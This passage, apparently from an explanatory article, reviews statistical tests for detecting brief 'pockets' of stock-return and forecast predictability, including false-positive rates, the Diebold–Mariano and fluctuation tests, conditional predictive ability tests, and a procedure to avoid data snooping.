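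However, chance would produce nearly as many detections. By the end of 2015, the false positive rates reach about 41%, 44% and 51% for windows of 15, 30 and 60 months. Ten predictors and three window lengths make 30 monitoring exercises, and about 14 of these should signal a pocket even if no predictor ever worked. MAX signalled a pocket in 17 of them and SEQ in 14. The technical indicators did better. With 60-month windows, MAX signalled a pocket for nine of ten, compared with about five expected by chance. But they are close variants of one another, such as moving averages over nine and 12 months, so their successes are not independent.

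The most convincing detections came early, when the false positive rate was still low. MAX detected pockets for both the dividend yield and the dividend–price ratio in February 2001, but these two variables are almost the same.

Most pockets ended soon after the rules detected them. Harvey and colleagues forecast returns with each economic predictor after a detection and with the average return otherwise. Their errors were mostly very close to those from always using the average return, and none of the improvements was significant. The researchers suggest that investors quickly trade the predictability away. But a run of luck would also tend to end soon after a rule picked it out for being unusually high, so the forecasts don't show whether a pocket was real and then closed or was false from the start.

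### Events that last only a few periods

Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, showed that standard comparisons of forecasts can miss a difference in accuracy that lasts only two or three quarters, as the pandemic recession did, even when the difference is large.

Suppose that two forecasts are equally accurate except in one period out of T, when the squared error difference is a very large number D. The average difference is D/T. But D also inflates the estimated standard deviation, which becomes approximately D/√T. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is then

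√T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1

The statistic never reaches the critical value of about 2, however large D is. The fluctuation test uses the same inflated standard deviation. For a window that contains the event, its statistic is approximately √(T/k), where T is the length of the sample and k is the length of the window. When the window covers 30% of the sample, the statistic is 1.8, well below the critical value of 3.01. A shorter window would raise the statistic, but Giacomini and Rossi found in simulations that the test becomes unreliable when the window is as short as 10% of the sample.

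Iacone and colleagues illustrated this by comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US nominal GDP growth with a naive forecast of no growth. The statistics below favour the survey.

| Sample | Survey's error relative to the naive forecast | Diebold–Mariano (critical value 2.03) | Fluctuation (critical value 3.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.22 | 7.27 | 5.83 |
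| 2000 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.16 | 1.92 | 2.49 |

The survey did much better than the naive forecast in 2020. Adding those three quarters improved its relative accuracy but made its advantage statistically insignificant.

For brief events, Iacone and colleagues recommend two other methods. If the event's date is known, a test by Donald Andrews (2003) compares the forecast difference at that date with those in normal times. If the date is unknown, they apply the MAX rule to the squared differences. They simulated 80 periods in which one forecaster's information became eight times as noisy in the last period. Andrews's test detected the change 67% of the time and the MAX rule 61%, compared with 3% for the Diebold–Mariano test and 2% for the fluctuation test. But when one forecast was better throughout, Andrews's test and the MAX rule rejected only about 5% of the time, no more than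 chance would produce.

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to leave short periods of extreme instability out of the main evaluation. That is reasonable if they choose the periods for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, such as a pandemic. Dropping periods after seeing the errors is another way of searching for a favorable result. For stock returns it could change the conclusion, because much of the predictors' success in Welch and Goyal's data came from 1973–75. A researcher should therefore report results both with and without such a period.

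### Conditioning on the state of the economy

All of these tests look for pockets by date. An alternative is to ask whether a predictor works when some observable condition holds, such as high volatility or high unemployment. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed such a test in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006). The null hypothesis is that nothing known today predicts which forecast will be more accurate next period. In the simplest case, the researcher regresses the next squared error difference on a state variable z:

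SEDₜ₊₁ = a + b·zₜ + eₜ₊₁

Under the null hypothesis, a and b are both zero. The test statistic combines the two and has a 5% critical value of 5.99, from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the test rejects, a forecaster can use the model whenever a + b·z is positive and the benchmark otherwise.

This approach can combine evidence from many brief episodes. Suppose a predictor has an R² of 0.4% in a state that occurs on one day in five. In 50 years of daily data, that state might occur in ten episodes of one year each. The expected t-statistic is about 1 for each episode but about 3.2 for all ten together. The forecaster also knows that a pocket has opened as soon as the state begins, without waiting for the model to build up a record of success.

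Farmer and colleagues use a similar rule, but their state variable is the model's own recent accuracy, which may be a much noisier signal than an outside variable such as unemployment.

The state must be observable at the time. Recessions are the best-known candidate, and Harvey and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Neely and co-authors in which both economic variables and technical indicators predicted stock returns substantially better in recessions. In Harvey and colleagues' own monitoring, the pockets for short-term and long-term interest rates did not coincide with recessions. Demetrescu and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Gargano, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann as evidence that macroeconomic information predicts returns only in recessions. They describe these as commodity returns, but the article's title, *Bond Return Predictability*, refers to bonds. An investor learns the dates of a recession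 too late to base a rule on them.

#### How conditioning can overfit

Researchers are also searching when they choose the state variable. If a researcher tests 20 independent state variables that have no real effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. Trying several thresholds for each variable raises this chance further.

There may also be far fewer independent observations than days or months in the sample. If a state has occurred in ten episodes but most of the gain came from one of them, the evidence is little stronger than that from a single pocket.

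Dotsey and colleagues found that conditioning inflation forecasts on the state of the economy no longer helped after 1984, even though Stock and Watson's results had made the unemployment gap look like an obvious choice of state variable.

### A procedure for finding pockets

These methods and their failures suggest a way to search for pockets without mistaking noise for predictability.

1. **Fix the rule in advance.** Before looking at the results, write down the predictors, the benchmark, the window lengths and the condition that opens and closes a pocket. If the rule uses a state variable, choose it for economic reasons and make sure that forecasters could have observed it at the time. Demetrescu and colleagues choose their subsamples without reference to the data for the same reason.

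2. **Use one-sided windows at every step and test the program.** Run the full procedure on a predictor made of random numbers. After the Clark–West correction, its forecasts inside pockets should on average be no better than the benchmark. If they are clearly better, the program is probably using future data. This check could have exposed the two-sided window in the original stock market code.

3. **Count the whole search in the critical values.** Build artificial histories in which nothing is predictable, as in the pocket bootstrap of Farmer and colleagues, and run every predictor, window and state variable on each one. Record the largest statistic from each history and compare the actual result with those. Draw the shocks to all predictors from the same dates, so that related predictors stay related and the correction is not too strict.

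4. **Report every variant.** Show the results for all the settings tried, including those that failed, and show where the preferred version ranks among them, as Cakici and colleagues did with their 19,440 variants. Report the results with and without any short, extreme period.

5. **Hold back later data.** Keep the most recent years out of every decision, including the choice of predictors, and use them once. If pockets cover a quarter of all days and have a daily R² of 0.4%, an expected t-statistic of 2 requires about 16 years of new data. Data from other countries could shorten the wait, but stock markets tend to move together, so ten countries provide much less evidence than ten independent samples.
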